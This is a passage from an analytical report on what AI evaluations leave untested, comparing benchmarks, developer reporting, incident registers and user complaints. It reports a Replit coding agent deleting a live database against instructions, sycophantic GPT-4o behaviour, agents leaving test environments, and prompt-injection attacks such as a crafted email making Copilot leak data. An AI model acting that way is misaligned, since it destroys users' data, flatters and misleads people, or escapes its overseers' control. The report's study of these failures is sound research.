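| 2025 (to September) | 47 | 0.23 | 0.57 | 0.81 | 0.06 |

Part of the fall may reflect a change in who releases models. Academic developers average 1.50 on environmental cost and non-profits 1.33, compared with 0.59 for industry, so a growing share of company releases would lower the average even if no developer changed its habits. Following one developer over time avoids this problem. Meta described its bias evaluations in detail for three early language models, OPT, Llama 1 and Llama 2, but mentioned them only vaguely for its most recent release in the study. Google and Anthropic show similar declines.

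Difficulty is an especially weak explanation for why developers don't report their environmental impact. A developer knows how many chips it ran and for how long. One interviewee pointed out that some computing providers won't reveal where their data centres are, which makes emissions harder to estimate, but a company could still publish its chip hours. Meta averages 2.75 on environmental cost across its models, so a large company can report this information.

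The case is less clear for bias. A developer might reasonably drop an aging benchmark that no longer shows anything useful. The scores also rose from 0.32 to 1.09 in the last quarter of the data, although that quarter had only 11 models. All these figures concern reporting, and a company may have kept running a test after it stopped publishing the results. In that case, only its incentive to publish changed.

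The interviewees' explanations mostly fit a change in incentives. One, who works on model design at an American company, said bias was "not a priority right now" and that the company played it down because of the political climate. The same interviewee said evaluations are often run only if they "support product adoption, directly affect business metrics, or if regulation forces us". Another said companies leave out environmental impact because they don't want to look bad. But others mentioned difficulty, including the time it takes to design a new evaluation and a shortage of research staff.

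These interviews are weaker evidence than the reports. Only five of the ten interviewees worked at for-profit companies. The interview guide also called for showing people charts of the trends before asking for an explanation, and people can easily think of a plausible reason for a trend they have just seen. The interviews are still persuasive because some people described their own employers' choices unflatteringly.

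### Subjects that are easy to score

In *Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns et al., 2025), 29 experts reviewed 445 language-model benchmarks from leading conferences. Of these, 81.3% based at least part of the score on exact matching, which compares a model's answer with a stored correct one, and only 13.0% used human ratings. Existing benchmarks supplied data for 42.6%, and fewer than 10% used complete real-world tasks.

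Convenience clearly affects how researchers test, but these figures don't show that it also affects which subjects they choose. Research agents, AI systems that try to do science, allow a better comparison because only some of their work has a checkable answer, and testing has concentrated on that work. *Autonomous Research Agents* (2026), a survey, describes several benchmarks that hide a published paper and score whether an agent can rediscover its findings. Others check a hypothesis against existing data. The survey found no benchmark that could determine whether a new idea was right when it matched no known paper and nobody could yet test it, even though such ideas are the most valuable thing a research agent could produce.

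Harm is also often hard to score because people disagree about it. Li, Tang and colleagues (2026) interviewed five developers of safety benchmarks for *Between Rigor and Reality*. One had built a mental-health benchmark and found that even clinical psychiatrists struggled to agree on what counted as harm. They reached acceptable agreement only after training sessions, group discussions and several rounds of labelling. Another developer thought that forcing labels to agree would remove real differences, since people in different cultures recognise different stereotypes.

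But ease of scoring can't explain the fall in bias reporting. BBQ is a multiple-choice test that a computer can mark, and bias tests did not become harder to run between 2022 and 2025. Developers also have to want the results of a test, however easy it is to score.

### Prestige, customers and rules

Researchers may gather around certain tests because high scores bring attention. *Who Defines "Best"?* (2026) cites a description of leaderboard competition as "AI as a sport", and *Benchmarking is Broken* (2025) notes that companies have reportedly spent hundreds of thousands of dollars on computing to get top scores on ARC-AGI, a test of abstract puzzles. The link between popular datasets and leaderboards in the Papers With Code archive fits this explanation. The desire for attention explains well why researchers keep returning to the same tests, but not as well why one subject became famous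 in the first place.

The money that companies spend on scores does not necessarily pay for better tests. Esposito and Zhang (2026), in *The Benchmark Ceiling*, argue that whoever builds a benchmark captures only part of its value, because competitors, customers and governments can all use the results. In their model, society should keep investing until the extra benefit equals the extra cost:

- best for society: extra benefit = extra cost
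- best for the producer: α × extra benefit = extra cost

Here α is the share of the benefit that the producer captures, between 0 and 1. Suppose that investing I million dollars in a benchmark creates a benefit worth 2√I million dollars. Society would do best with an investment of $1 million. A producer who captures a quarter of the benefit (α = 1/4) would do best by investing only $62,500, a sixteenth as much.

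The model explains why total investment is too low, but not why it is uneven. One reason may be that α probably differs between subjects. A company that sells a coding agent captures much of the value of a good coding benchmark, because it can use the benchmark to improve and advertise its product, but it captures almost none of the value of a test that shows its model could help someone build a weapon, or of a report on its moderators' working conditions. This would help explain why agent benchmarks concentrate on programming.

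Concern for reputation can encourage testing or discourage it. One of Reuel and colleagues' interviewees said companies focus on toxic content because it is already part of how they manage corporate risk, while bias and unequal performance are less closely tied to reputation. If a chatbot insults people, users will publish screenshots, so the company benefits from finding the problem first. If training a model used a lot of electricity, outsiders may never find out unless the company tells them. Fear of embarrassment would therefore lead companies to test for failures the public can see and say nothing about those it can't, which is roughly the pattern in the developers' reports.

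Regulation explains less about where testing effort currently goes than one might expect. Developers were tracking hacking and persuasion before the EU's Code of Practice named them, so the Code partly followed company practice. Its clearest effect may be to keep tests for a risk running after a company has lost interest, as with OpenAI's testing for manipulation.

### The cost of independent testing

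A multiple-choice exam takes little computing to run and is easy to shorten. *AI evals are becoming the new compute bottleneck* (2026) reports that researchers cut MMLU from 14,000 questions to 100 with an error of about 2%. Many static benchmarks, which use fixed questions and single answers, can rank models in nearly the same order with a hundredth of the computing. For benchmarks of agents, the best reduction is a factor of 2 to 3.5, because each task is long and variable. No general method reduces the computing needed for tests that require an agent to train other models.

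| Benchmark | What one evaluation involves | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified Mini | Repairing 50 software faults | $4–1,600 |
| GAIA | General tasks for an AI assistant | $8–2,829 |
| MLE-bench | Entering 75 machine-learning competitions | about $5,500 |
| PaperBench | Replicating 20 research papers | about $9,500 |

These prices cover a single try, often with models that are now old. Measuring consistency requires repeated tries, which multiply the cost. The Holistic Agent Leaderboard, an independent project, spent about $40,000 testing nine models on nine benchmarks once. Testing them eight times would have cost about $320,000. This helps explain why so few agent benchmarks test robustness.

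Cost explains the gaps in outsiders' testing better than the gaps in developers' testing. A company that spends $50 million or more on training a model can easily afford $9,500, but a university group that wants to compare several models may not be able to. Waiting would make the tests cheaper, because the price of running a model with any given ability falls quickly. But in his talk *Rising Cost of Evaluations, Falling Cost of Intelligence*, Ben Cottier warns that the same fall in price gives more people access to the ability. He estimates that testing new capabilities thoroughly and promptly could cost millions of dollars a year.

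Some tests are expensive to build as well as to run. Axios' *The people testing AI for danger can't keep up* (2026) reports that EquiStamp, an evaluation company, was asked to build a harder version of a popular hacking benchmark, in which models would have to find and exploit serious unpublished flaws. EquiStamp's chief executive, Chris Canal, said doing this responsibly would mean buying information about such flaws for $50,000 to $100,000 each, in competition with the Russian and North Korean governments. Forty tasks would cost $2–4 million before anyone tested a model. According to Canal, one leading AI company suggested letting its model look for new flaws on the open internet instead.

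### Access

Testers need access to the model as well as money. In July 2026, some testers told Axios that they now had only days with a model before release instead of weeks. Several groups often shared one connection that limited how many requests they could send, so they couldn't run large tests in time. Lawrence Chan, a former METR researcher, said these problems arose because companies give access voluntarily: "As a result, you have to stay on their good side."

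This dependence could affect what outsiders test and how thoroughly they test it. A tester who wants to be invited back has a reason to choose subjects that the company also cares about. There is no direct evidence that testers do this, and Chan described the pressure without saying that it had biased any choice of test. But such a bias would be hard to detect, because there is no record of a test that nobody proposed.

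Limited access also deprives developers of useful information. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) notes that British and American government testers found safety problems before release that developers then fixed. It argues for independent audits partly because a company that wants to release a model is poorly placed to judge whether its precautions are enough.

### What funders say is missing

If lack of money causes a gap, a large grant programme should help to close it. Open Philanthropy, a grant-making organisation now called Coefficient Giving, asked for proposals for difficult agent benchmarks in November 2023 and had awarded $25 million by July 2024. The British and American governments soon used at least two of the resulting benchmarks, Cybench for hacking and LAB-Bench for biology research, to test Claude 3.5 Sonnet and OpenAI's o1. Some of this work might have happened without the grants,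 but the results suggest that lack of money had been an obstacle.

The organisation then opened a second round, with grants of $200,000 to $5 million, according to Open Philanthropy's *Improving capability evaluations for AI governance*. The call for this round, Coefficient Giving's *Capability evaluations are not on track*, describes three gaps. The first is a lack of tests hard enough to "rule in" a danger, meaning that a high score would be strong evidence that a model could cause serious harm. Most existing tests can only rule a danger out. The call gives priority to testing whether models can do AI research, adapt to unfamiliar hostile environments, undermine human oversight, and hack. The second gap is in the science of evaluation, such as predicting how much a model will improve with better tools. The third is a lack of secure access for outside testers.

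A week before the 2025 deadline, one of the organisation's staff wrote in *Evals projects I'd like to see* that many strong proposals for new benchmarks had arrived, but plenty of easily achievable work remained on access and the science of evaluation. Researchers responded most readily to the part of the call that asked for new benchmarks. A benchmark is a familiar product that earns citations, whereas better access requires cooperation from companies, which a grant can't buy.

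Biological weapons are not among the four priorities, although the funder was willing to consider other capabilities. The call doesn't explain the omission. The funder may have thought other people were already doing the work, considered public biology tests too risky, or ranked the danger lower.

### Neglect or restraint?

A missing public test is not always a mistake. A developer may have good reason to think a risk is low, may test for it in private, or may fear that a public benchmark would become a training target. Training a model to do well on a benchmark of virus design, for example, would make the model more dangerous. Coefficient Giving asked for guidance on how to avoid this, and on how to handle test questions that are dangerous or classified.

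These reasons have different consequences that an outsider can look for.

| Reason for the gap | Evidence to look for |
|---|---|
| Low prior risk | A published argument, written before the model's release, that states what would change the developer's mind |
| Private test | A named test with a date and procedure, or confirmation from an independent tester |
| Fear of creating a training target | No public questions, but private or government tests of the same skill |
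| Neglect | No argument, no sign of a private test, or a test that ended without a reason |

A low prior risk is easiest to check when a model is well behind the leading ones, since general benchmarks can confirm that.

AI companies commonly test their models privately. The industry developers whom Li, Tang and colleagues interviewed relied on red-teaming, user logs and feedback for their own safety evaluations, not on published benchmarks. A shortage of public benchmarks may therefore be a poor guide to what a company tests, although we can't tell how general this is from five interviews, none of them about weapons or hacking. Companies also publish some results late. Fairness results for OpenAI's GPT-3.5 appeared about a year and a half after its release, so a count made at launch would have included a gap that was partly due to late publication.

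A company can keep its test questions secret and still show that it isn't ignoring a risk. Esposito and Zhang recommend publishing how a test was built, who reviewed it and how it is scored, while protecting the questions. If a company doesn't publish this information, the need to keep the questions secret can't be the reason.

The fear that a benchmark will become a training target applies only when training on it would teach a model a dangerous skill. It can't justify silence about electricity use or moderators' pay, and training a model on a bias benchmark would at worst make the score meaningless. The fear more plausibly explains the shortage of public tests of whether models can help make biological weapons. It is less convincing for hacking, since researchers have published many hacking benchmarks and funders have asked for harder ones.

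Outsiders often can't tell these reasons apart. A company that never thought of a risk, one that tested for it and found nothing, and one that tested for it and disliked the result may all publish the same thing. Even the existence of a classified test may be secret. A researcher who counts benchmarks or system cards can't tell which of these happened, though an auditor with access to the company's internal records usually could.

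Coefficient Giving wants research into cryptographic methods that would let a developer prove it had run a particular test on a particular model without handing over the model. It expects this to require significant breakthroughs. Even then, the proof would cover only the tests the developer chose to disclose, so it could still run other tests and not publish unwelcome results.

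## Do reported incidents resemble what is tested?

Several organisations keep incident registers, which are records of harm. Unlike jobs data and lists of dangers, these registers show what has already gone wrong. If many of the incidents are of a kind that benchmarks leave out, this may be a sign of neglect, depending on how incidents get into the registers.

### How an event gets into a register

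The AI Incident Database accepts news stories, court filings and other sources from the public, and its editors group those that describe the same event. It held 6,173 reports in May (McGregor, 2026, *The Next 6,173 AI Incident Reports*). *Editorial and Research Guide for the AI Incident Database* (Atherton and McGregor, 2026) defines an incident as an alleged harm or near harm in which an AI system is implicated. Editors ask whether the harm would probably have happened in much the same way without the system. They do not judge whether every allegation is true.

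The database's definition excludes most cases in which a safeguard worked and nearly all everyday errors. If a worker cuts the power to a robot that is moving dangerously, the event counts as a near harm, but it usually doesn't if the robot detects the fault and shuts itself down. A chatbot's wrong answer usually doesn't count unless it has a concrete harmful consequence.

The OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy countries, runs a monitor that relies on news alone. A commercial service groups articles into events, and language models sort the events about AI into incidents (actual harm), hazards (harm that could plausibly follow) and unrelated news. The OECD's *Overview and methodology of the AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor* puts the number of incidents and hazards at around 10 a day in one place and an average of 30 a day in another. *The Watchtower Imperative* (Williams and Scurrell,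 2026) reports that the Stanford AI Index counted 362 incidents in 2025, or about one a day. Even the OECD's lower figure is about ten times that. Hazards explain some of the difference, and a long-running story may also enter the monitor more than once.

The MIT AI Incident Tracker uses a language model to sort the AI Incident Database's reports by MIT's own list of risks, according to the AI Incident Database's *Scalable AI Incident Classification*. Because both use the same reports, agreement between them is not independent confirmation. The MIT AI Risk Repository's *AI Incident Tracker* shows no more than three socioeconomic or environmental incidents in any year. Most of the recent incidents with a malicious actor are frauds, scams or targeted attacks, and few are cyberattacks. Yet CrowdStrike, a security company, saw an 89% rise in a year in attacks by adversaries who use AI. Victims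 and investigators probably report these attacks elsewhere.

Incident counts are not rates, because three things determine them:

recorded incidents = uses of AI × harms per use × share of harms that reach the register

Stanford's count of reported incidents rose from 233 in 2024 to 362 in 2025, an increase of 55%. A 55% increase in use would produce the same rise even if systems were no more dangerous, and so would more interest from journalists. Williams and Scurrell think the counts severely understate harm, because companies have commercial reasons not to disclose it and the law requires only serious cases to be reported. They may well be right, but they also treat the rising count as a sign that safety work is falling behind deployment, and the count alone can't show that.

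Atherton and McGregor expect the AI Incident Database to over-represent wealthy countries, prominent companies, spectacular events and English-language reporting. Some of this bias comes from how the database began. According to its history page, researchers found some early incidents by searching Google and reading the first three pages of results. *The First Taxonomy of AI Incidents*, published by the database, acknowledges that Google, Facebook and Amazon are among the most-reported companies partly because staff at partner organisations supplied much of the original data.

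Biased records still allow comparisons between the cases in them. *From Incidents to Insights* (2025) compares similar incidents to examine why some drew a response from companies or authorities and others did not. Trends in coverage need more caution. The OECD's *Trends in AI incidents and hazards reported by the media* tracks how 14 themes' shares of coverage change, and a theme's share can fall while its incidents become more common.

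### Agents that fail without an attacker

In July 2025 a coding agent on Replit, a platform for building software, reportedly deleted a live database during a code freeze. Nobody had hacked or tricked the agent, and it had received repeated instructions not to change anything.

Kumar, HN and colleagues (2026), in *The Agent Incident Registry*, collected 487 records of AI agents failing or proving vulnerable, from 2022 to early September 2026. They searched 17 types of source, including vulnerability databases, court records and the press, and merged duplicates. Each record needed a retrievable source and a supporting quotation. One person settled the labels and another checked them all, but the checker could see the original decisions, so the study has no measure of independent agreement.

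The registry separates real harm from demonstrations. The Replit deletion counts as real harm. In June 2025 researchers showed that a crafted email could make Microsoft 365 Copilot leak data. This counts as a demonstration because there is no record of harm to a customer.

The last two columns of the next table cover only generative AI systems that took the action themselves, and are calculated from the paper's breakdown by level of autonomy.

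| Type of record | All records | With real harm | Generative agents that acted | With real harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attack or attempted attack in real use | 110 | 92 | 56 | 44 |
| Failure with no attacker | 92 | 87 | 38 | 34 |
| Vulnerability that someone disclosed responsibly | 199 | 2 | 164 | 2 |
| Research demonstration | 86 | 3 | 78 | 1 |
| Total | 487 | 184 | 336 | 81 |

Failures with no attacker make up 87 of the 184 records with real harm, or 47%. The figures imply that 44 of the 92 failures with no attacker involved physical machines that do not use generative AI, which we would not expect a benchmark for language-model agents to cover. But among generative agents that acted, 34 of the 81 records with real harm (42%) had no attacker, so the physical machines do not explain the result.

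The overall share of records with real harm is a poor measure of how dangerous agents are. Among the 336 records of generative agents that acted, 24% involved real harm. One security research site supplied 75 of these records, none with real harm, and excluding them raises the share to 31%.

Kumar and colleagues then compared the registry with InjecAgent, the benchmark of hidden instructions. Its 1,054 cases come from combining 17 tools that a user might call on with 62 attacks, and in every case an attacker has planted an instruction in what a tool returns. The researchers matched the tools to the registry's 12 kinds of deployment:

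- enterprise assistants: 434 cases (7 tools × 62 attacks)
- browser agents: 434 cases (7 × 62)
- coding agents: 186 cases (3 × 62)
- the other nine kinds, including consumer chatbots and systems of several agents: none

InjecAgent covers coding agents, but none of its 186 coding cases resembles the Replit deletion, because all involve an attacker. A test for that failure might give an agent a database, an instruction not to change it and a routine task that goes wrong, then check whether the data are intact. Kumar and colleagues suggest varying the workload, the state of the system, the agent's permissions and its chances to recover from an error.

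The figure of 3 out of 12 depends on how one matches tools to deployments. A literal count would give InjecAgent only one kind, because it runs in a single generic agent framework. InjecAgent was also designed to study one type of attack, and some other agent benchmarks test failures that involve no attacker, although attacks get more attention. The comparison therefore shows what a good score on InjecAgent doesn't rule out, but it can't show that the whole field has missed these failures.

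The researchers work for a company that sells security products for agents, so it benefits from a long list of agent failures. They acknowledge that this is a conflict of interest in collecting and labelling the records. They also warn that the number of records should not determine which benchmarks to build. A malware campaign with thousands of victims and a single deleted database each count as one record, so the most common type of record may not be the most harmful.

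### Incidents involving children

*Safe by Benchmark, Unsafe in Practice* (Jiao, Chen and colleagues, 2026) is a larger study of harm to people under 18, whom benchmark designers seldom consider. It examined 1,331 publicly reported events in which AI plausibly harmed a minor or could have done so. The OECD's monitor supplied 1,143 of them (86%), a public repository called AIAAIC supplied 141, and the AI Incident Database 47. The sample therefore depends heavily on what newspapers cover.

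After a pilot phase, two researchers coded each incident separately, then settled their disagreements. For each incident, they recorded one harm to the child, one wider harm to society and the one failure most directly involved. The harm to the child was clear enough to code in 1,219 cases. Of these, 475 (39%) concerned the child's dignity or how AI depicted them, mostly through sexualised images or sexual exploitation. Another 409 (34%) involved psychological harm, including compulsive use and self-harm.

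| Main failure | Incidents | Share | Most common type |
|---|---|---|---|
| How people designed, deployed or governed the product | 779 | 59% | Violating the norms of the setting (398) |
| Misuse | 297 | 22% | Malicious use (228) |
| Model or technical fault | 196 | 15% | Lack of robustness or reliability (128) |
| Handling of private data | 59 | 4% | Leaks of private information |

Jiao and colleagues conclude that tests of a model alone, though necessary, could not have anticipated the most commonly reported harms. Three cases illustrate their reasoning:

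- At a Spanish school in 2023, pupils used an app to make fake nude images of classmates. The girls in the pictures had never used the app, so no check on its users could have protected them.
- In 2024 a 14-year-old died by suicide after months of conversation with a chatbot persona on Character.AI. A relationship like this can become harmful even if no single reply breaks a safety rule.
- In 2025 a weapons detector at a high school near Baltimore mistook a bag of crisps for a gun, and armed police handcuffed the student. The error was ordinary, but nobody had to confirm the alarm before the police responded.

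The coding is less reliable for failures than for harms. On a random sample of 150 incidents, Krippendorff's alpha, another measure of agreement beyond chance, was 0.73 for harms and 0.67 for failures. The usual threshold for firm conclusions is 0.80, so the researchers call their findings on failures provisional. But the totals for the table's four rows are probably more reliable than the alpha for failures suggests. The coders had the most trouble telling violated norms from broken regulations, and improper use from malicious use, and each of these pairs lies within one row.

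A bigger problem for the conclusion is that testing can find problems that are not mainly model faults. Snapchat's chatbot discussed unsuitable topics with accounts registered to 13-year-olds, which the researchers treat as a violation of norms. A tester could have found this before launch by opening such an account and chatting. Simulated conversations over many sessions might also reveal some kinds of emotional dependence. The study did not check its 779 incidents against existing benchmarks, so that figure is not a count of harms that testing would have missed.

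The argument is stronger for the Spanish and Baltimore cases. In the Spanish case, testing an app made to undress people in photographs would only have confirmed that it worked as its makers intended. At the Baltimore school, a test of the detector could have measured its false alarms, but only a rehearsal of the whole procedure would have shown that a false alarm could bring armed police to a student.

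Incidents involving children have seldom revealed a kind of risk that experts had overlooked. *Child Safety in Generative AI* (Kong, 2026) compares expert guidance on risks to children with 90 relevant incidents from two databases. Most of the incidents fitted categories the experts had already named, which Kong attributes to people's tendency to report extreme cases.

A risk that experts have named can still lack a good test. Kong used 13 incidents from education to generate 65 unsafe requests and tried them on three versions of Llama Guard, a filter for unsafe prompts, which caught only 48–51% of them. But 37 of the requests concerned academic dishonesty, such as help with cheating in an exam, which a general safety filter may not be meant to block, so the low scores partly reflect different definitions of "unsafe".

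### Experts' rankings against incident data

OWASP, a software security organisation, publishes a list of the ten most important risks in applications built on language models. For the 2026 edition, published in August, about 29 practitioners scored the candidate risks. *Incident-Data Robustness Analysis of the OWASP Top 10 for LLM Applications (2026)* (Lambros and Wilson, 2026) compares the practitioners' ranking with one based on 6,639 records. Three language models sorted the records into 20 categories, and a statistical model adjusted the counts for labelling errors.

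The two rankings barely agreed. Weighted kappa was 0.20, with a 90% interval from −0.16 to 0.57, so the agreement could be no better than chance. These were the five largest mismatches:

| Risk | Experts' rank | Incident rank |
|---|---|---|
| Prompt injection (instructions that hijack a model) | 1 | 12 |
| Poisoning an agent's long-term memory | 4 | 16 |
| Attacks through the interface that connects models to tools | 7 | 16 |
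| Misinformation | 13 | 2 |
| Use of AI as a weapon | 17 | 8 |

Lambros and Wilson plausibly suggest that prompt injection ranks low in the data because developers defend against it, and that attacks on memory and tool interfaces are too new to have left many records. They attribute the high rank of AI as a weapon to the category's breadth, since it includes deepfakes and disinformation, but this cannot be the whole explanation. Such stories come from the AIAAIC repository, which supplied only 342 of the 6,639 records. The category has 863 records, so at least 521 must have come from the three software vulnerability databases that supplied the rest.

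Those databases also limit what the comparison can show. A vulnerability advisory describes a flaw that a researcher may have found before anyone exploited it. In the Agent Incident Registry, only 2 of the 199 responsibly disclosed vulnerabilities involved real harm. Lambros and Wilson are therefore mostly comparing the experts' ranking with published flaws rather than with harm people have suffered.

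They call the experts' ranking robust because none of the four language models they tested improved on the labels behind the incident ranking. Three of the four had also sorted the records originally, so this result is only a weak reason to trust the incident ranking more, and it is not evidence of whether the experts are right. The labels were judged against 1,200 records that only one of the authors had reviewed. About 38% of these records belonged in none of the 20 categories, yet the system behind the ranking gave every record a category. Both authors also help lead the OWASP project whose list they were checking.

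OWASP gave the experts' vote a weight of 0.75 and the incident data 0.25. For three risks, the data could not establish a detection rate, so OWASP used the vote alone. This is a reasonable way to treat weak evidence, though any fixed weighting requires judging how much to trust each source.

### What users complain about

Incident registers leave out most of the small failures that people encounter every day. *Towards Trustworthy AI* (Li, Ma and colleagues, 2025) examines these failures using 4,438 Reddit posts and 48,797 comments about seven chatbots, including ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini, from November 2022 to June 2025. A language model sorted the problems described into seven categories from the US government's framework for managing AI risk. Its categories matched those of human coders for 87% of a 200-item sample.

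About 58% of the reported problems concerned validity and reliability, such as invented facts, inconsistent performance and misunderstood requests. Another 16% concerned accountability and transparency. Safety accounted for 6%, fairness for 5% and privacy for 4%. Some category names are misleading. For example, many of the complaints about Claude under "secure and resilient" concerned unstable service rather than attacks.

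Li, Ma and colleagues see a gap between these complaints and technical research, which emphasises risks such as bias and opacity. But they did not measure how much research each subject receives, and exams such as MMLU already test factual accuracy heavily. The complaints are more plausibly evidence of too few tests for consistency and for whether a model has understood what a person wants.

More than a quarter of the questions that Prandi and colleagues examined in general benchmarks concerned bias, compared with 5% of complaints here. This difference doesn't show that bias gets too much testing. Users see only their own answers and usually can't tell whether the chatbot treats other groups better, whereas anyone can notice an invented reference. Reddit's users are also not typical of the public, and the researchers could retrieve only the most popular posts.

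### Which mismatches survive the biases

Incident data are a poor basis for deciding that a risk gets too much testing. Suppose two risks would each cause 100 reported harms a year without testing, and testing prevents 90 of the harms from the first. A register will then show 10 incidents from the first risk and 100 from the second. Moving all the testing to the second risk because of these figures would bring back the 90 harms. Prompt injection's low incident rank, for example, may partly reflect successful defences.

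Rare catastrophes are even harder to assess from incident reports. If an AI-enabled biological attack had a 1% chance of happening each year, there would be a 95% chance of seeing none in five years. A category with no reported incidents could therefore reflect either a negligible risk or one that would justify a great deal of testing.

Because the registry is biased, its 34 harmful failures of generative agents with no attacker cannot be used to estimate how often agents fail this way. They do show that a benchmark made up entirely of attacks omits a real source of harm. The registry probably makes these failures look rarer than they are, because security researchers build reputations by publishing vulnerabilities, while a company whose agent has deleted the company's files has little reason to tell anyone.

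The mismatch over slow harms persists for a similar reason. Jiao and colleagues expect emotional dependence and subtle persuasion to be under-reported because they develop in private and rarely produce a single newsworthy event. Williams and Scurrell point out that fixed pre-release tests miss harms that build up over months. Most safety benchmarks test one exchange at a time, so both the tests and the incident registers are likely to miss these harms. The same may be true of socioeconomic harm, where the count of three incidents a year reflects what qualifies as an incident more than how much harm there is.

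The third well-supported mismatch is unreliability in ordinary use. Benchmarks measure whether a system can do a task far more often than whether it will do the task safely every time. Yet unreliability is the largest category of complaint on Reddit, and a lack of capability or robustness accounts for most system failures in the MIT tracker. In the study of children, reliability faults outnumber invented facts by 128 to 47. The MIT tracker and the study of children share some records, but Reddit complaints reach researchers by a different route, so news coverage is unlikely to explain the whole pattern.

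## Are thinly tested risks noticed later?

Thin testing would do little damage if institutions learned of neglected risks just as quickly in other ways, such as through complaints, lawsuits or news reports. No published study appears to have directly tested whether they do. A direct test would count the evaluations of each risk before anything went wrong, then measure how long developers and authorities took to act after something did. Several studies have done part of this, and the dates of six recent cases add some evidence.

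### The nearest studies

In *Whose Risks Count?*, Allmendinger, Bogucka and colleagues (2026) asked whether companies had warned investors about a type of AI risk before an incident of that type. Companies registered with the US securities regulator must disclose risks that a reasonable investor would consider important. They collected 9,001 incidents and 18,229 filings from 328 companies, and sorted both by the 24 risk types in MIT's list. For 1,901 incidents, they had filings from before and after the incident.

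| | Risk type disclosed before the incident | Not disclosed before |
|---|---|---|
| Disclosed afterwards | 845 (44.5%) | 99 (5.2%) |
| Not disclosed afterwards | 7 (0.4%) | 950 (50.0%) |

Companies had not disclosed the risk type in their filings before 1,049 of the incidents, and they disclosed it afterwards in only 99 of those cases (9%). Filings covered the risk types of 67% of system failures, but only 2% of social harms such as damage to the information people rely on.

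The study did not count tests, so it can't show whether testing affects when risks are noticed. A company that leaves a risk out of a filing may still know about it, since it may have no duty to mention a harm to other people if investors lose nothing. Disclosure is also weak evidence of awareness, because almost half of the valid matches rested on a general sentence about the company's AI as a whole. The method is more useful here than the result, since a study of testing could reuse the fixed list of risks and the comparison of dated documents.

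Companies can be slow to recognise a risk even after researchers have studied it. *Abuse Risks are Often Inherent to Product Features* (2025) examined AI vendors' policies for handling reports of security flaws, and found that they lagged behind both academic research and actual incidents in addressing AI vulnerabilities. In 2016, researchers published the first attack that copies a model by querying it. Yet 70% of the policies' mentions of AI dated from 2023 and 2024, compared with 46% of the academic articles and 45% of the incidents. ChatGPT's release in late 2022 probably explains much of this concentration, since it drew widespread attention to AI at once.

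Researchers and developers also notice different risks. *The AI Model Risk Catalog* (2025) compares the risks developers list in their models' documentation with recorded harms and with the risks from researchers in MIT's list. Overreliance on AI and loss of human agency made up 7% of the researchers' risks, 2% of the recorded harms and 0.6% of the developers' risks. It is likely that researchers noticed these risks before many such harms were recorded and that developers were late to notice them.

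*On Forecasting Lags in AI Risk Evaluation* (Bova, 2025) simulates how a tight budget delays detection. In the simulation, the length of tasks AI can complete doubles about every seven months, and a task that takes a person twice as long costs twice as much to test. A complete evaluation includes tasks that the system completes between 10% and 90% of the time. When money is short, testers drop the hardest tasks first.

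Suppose a complete evaluation runs from one-hour tasks to 16-hour tasks. Bova's cost formula then gives:

longest affordable task, in hours = 1 + 15 × share of the full budget

Half the budget pays for tasks of up to 8.5 hours, and a tenth pays for tasks of up to 2.5 hours. Because the hardest tasks are so expensive, halving the budget only about halves the maximum difficulty it can cover.

The effect on detection depended on how testers used the results. Bova set a danger threshold at tasks that take a person about two weeks. One method, which resembles what developers usually do, adds up success rates and gives harder tasks more weight. It detected the crossing of the threshold late unless the budget was almost complete, and it became more likely to miss the crossing altogether as the budget shrank. Fitting an S-shaped curve to the results, as METR does, avoided the delay even with a small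 budget.

The curve-fitting method had an advantage because the simulated results came from S-shaped curves. Real abilities may jump, in which case results on easy tasks would be little help in predicting results on hard ones. Bova also measured the delay only in runs where detection eventually happened, which leaves out the worst outcomes, where it never did.

Competition between AI companies can be an obstacle as well as money. *Quantifying detection rates for dangerous capabilities* (2024), an earlier paper by Bova and two colleagues, notes that competition can stop testers from producing a good estimate and can also stop the people in charge from acting on one.

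### Four dates for each risk

Comparing real cases requires four dates:

- **First public test:** the earliest published evaluation with its own tasks and score for the risk.
- **First use in a release decision:** the earliest point at which a result could stop or change a release.
- **First serious real case:** the earliest event outside a test in which the risk caused serious harm, or in which AI demonstrated the dangerous ability on a real target.
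- **First institutional response:** the earliest action over the risk by a developer, regulator or other body with power to act.

The detection lag is the time from the first serious case to the first institutional response. It is negative if the response came first. In the table, "by" before a date means that the event happened on or before that date.

| Risk | First public test | First use in a release decision | First serious real case | First institutional response |
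|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sycophancy | 2022 | Promised in May 2025 | April 24–25, 2025 | OpenAI, April 27, 2025; US states, December 9, 2025 |
| Emotional reliance | By March 2025 | Announced in October 2025 | By 2024 | Italy, February 2, 2023 |
| Biological weapons | By 2024 | By August 2024 | None known | Release rule by August 2024; extra safeguards in 2025 |
| Hacking | By March 2024 | By August 2024 | By 2025 | Release rule by August 2024; access limits in April 2026 |
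| Codebreaking | By 2024, as puzzles in hacking tests | None known | July 2026 | Withdrawal of HAWK, July 29, 2026 |
| Agents leaving test environments | – | – | 2026 | European Commission, by mid-October 2026 |

### Sycophancy

Researchers could measure sycophancy more than two years before it became a public problem. *From Preference Data to Personalization* (2026) traces the early work to Perez and colleagues, who found in 2022 that larger models more often repeated a user's preferred answer. In 2023, Sharma and colleagues studied five AI assistants and found responses that matched users' views or copied their mistakes (both dates are from *When Large Language Models contradict humans?*, 2023).

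*DarkBench* (Kran, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025), a newer test of whether chatbots manipulate their users, appeared only weeks before OpenAI's faulty April update to GPT-4o. It used 660 prompts on 14 models. An earlier version of GPT-4o gave sycophantic answers 16% of the time, which would not have caused alarm, since the average was 13% and the range was 1% to 32%. The test looked for slight dishonesty that reinforces a user's existing opinions, such as climate scepticism, whereas after the April update the model also praised impulsive plans and fuelled anger.

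If the prompts were split evenly among the benchmark's six subjects, 110 concerned sycophancy, and GPT-4o's score of 16% had a margin of error of about seven percentage points. Running the same prompts on the April update could have revealed a large increase in the score. But it is impossible to know whether the score would have risen much, because the update's worst behaviour was different from what the prompts tested.

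OpenAI thinks the sycophancy came from combining several changes that had each looked useful separately. One change rewarded the model for answers users had given a thumbs-up, which weakened the main reward signal that had limited sycophancy. Before the launch, some expert testers said the model "felt" slightly off. OpenAI released it anyway because the small group of users who tried it had liked it.

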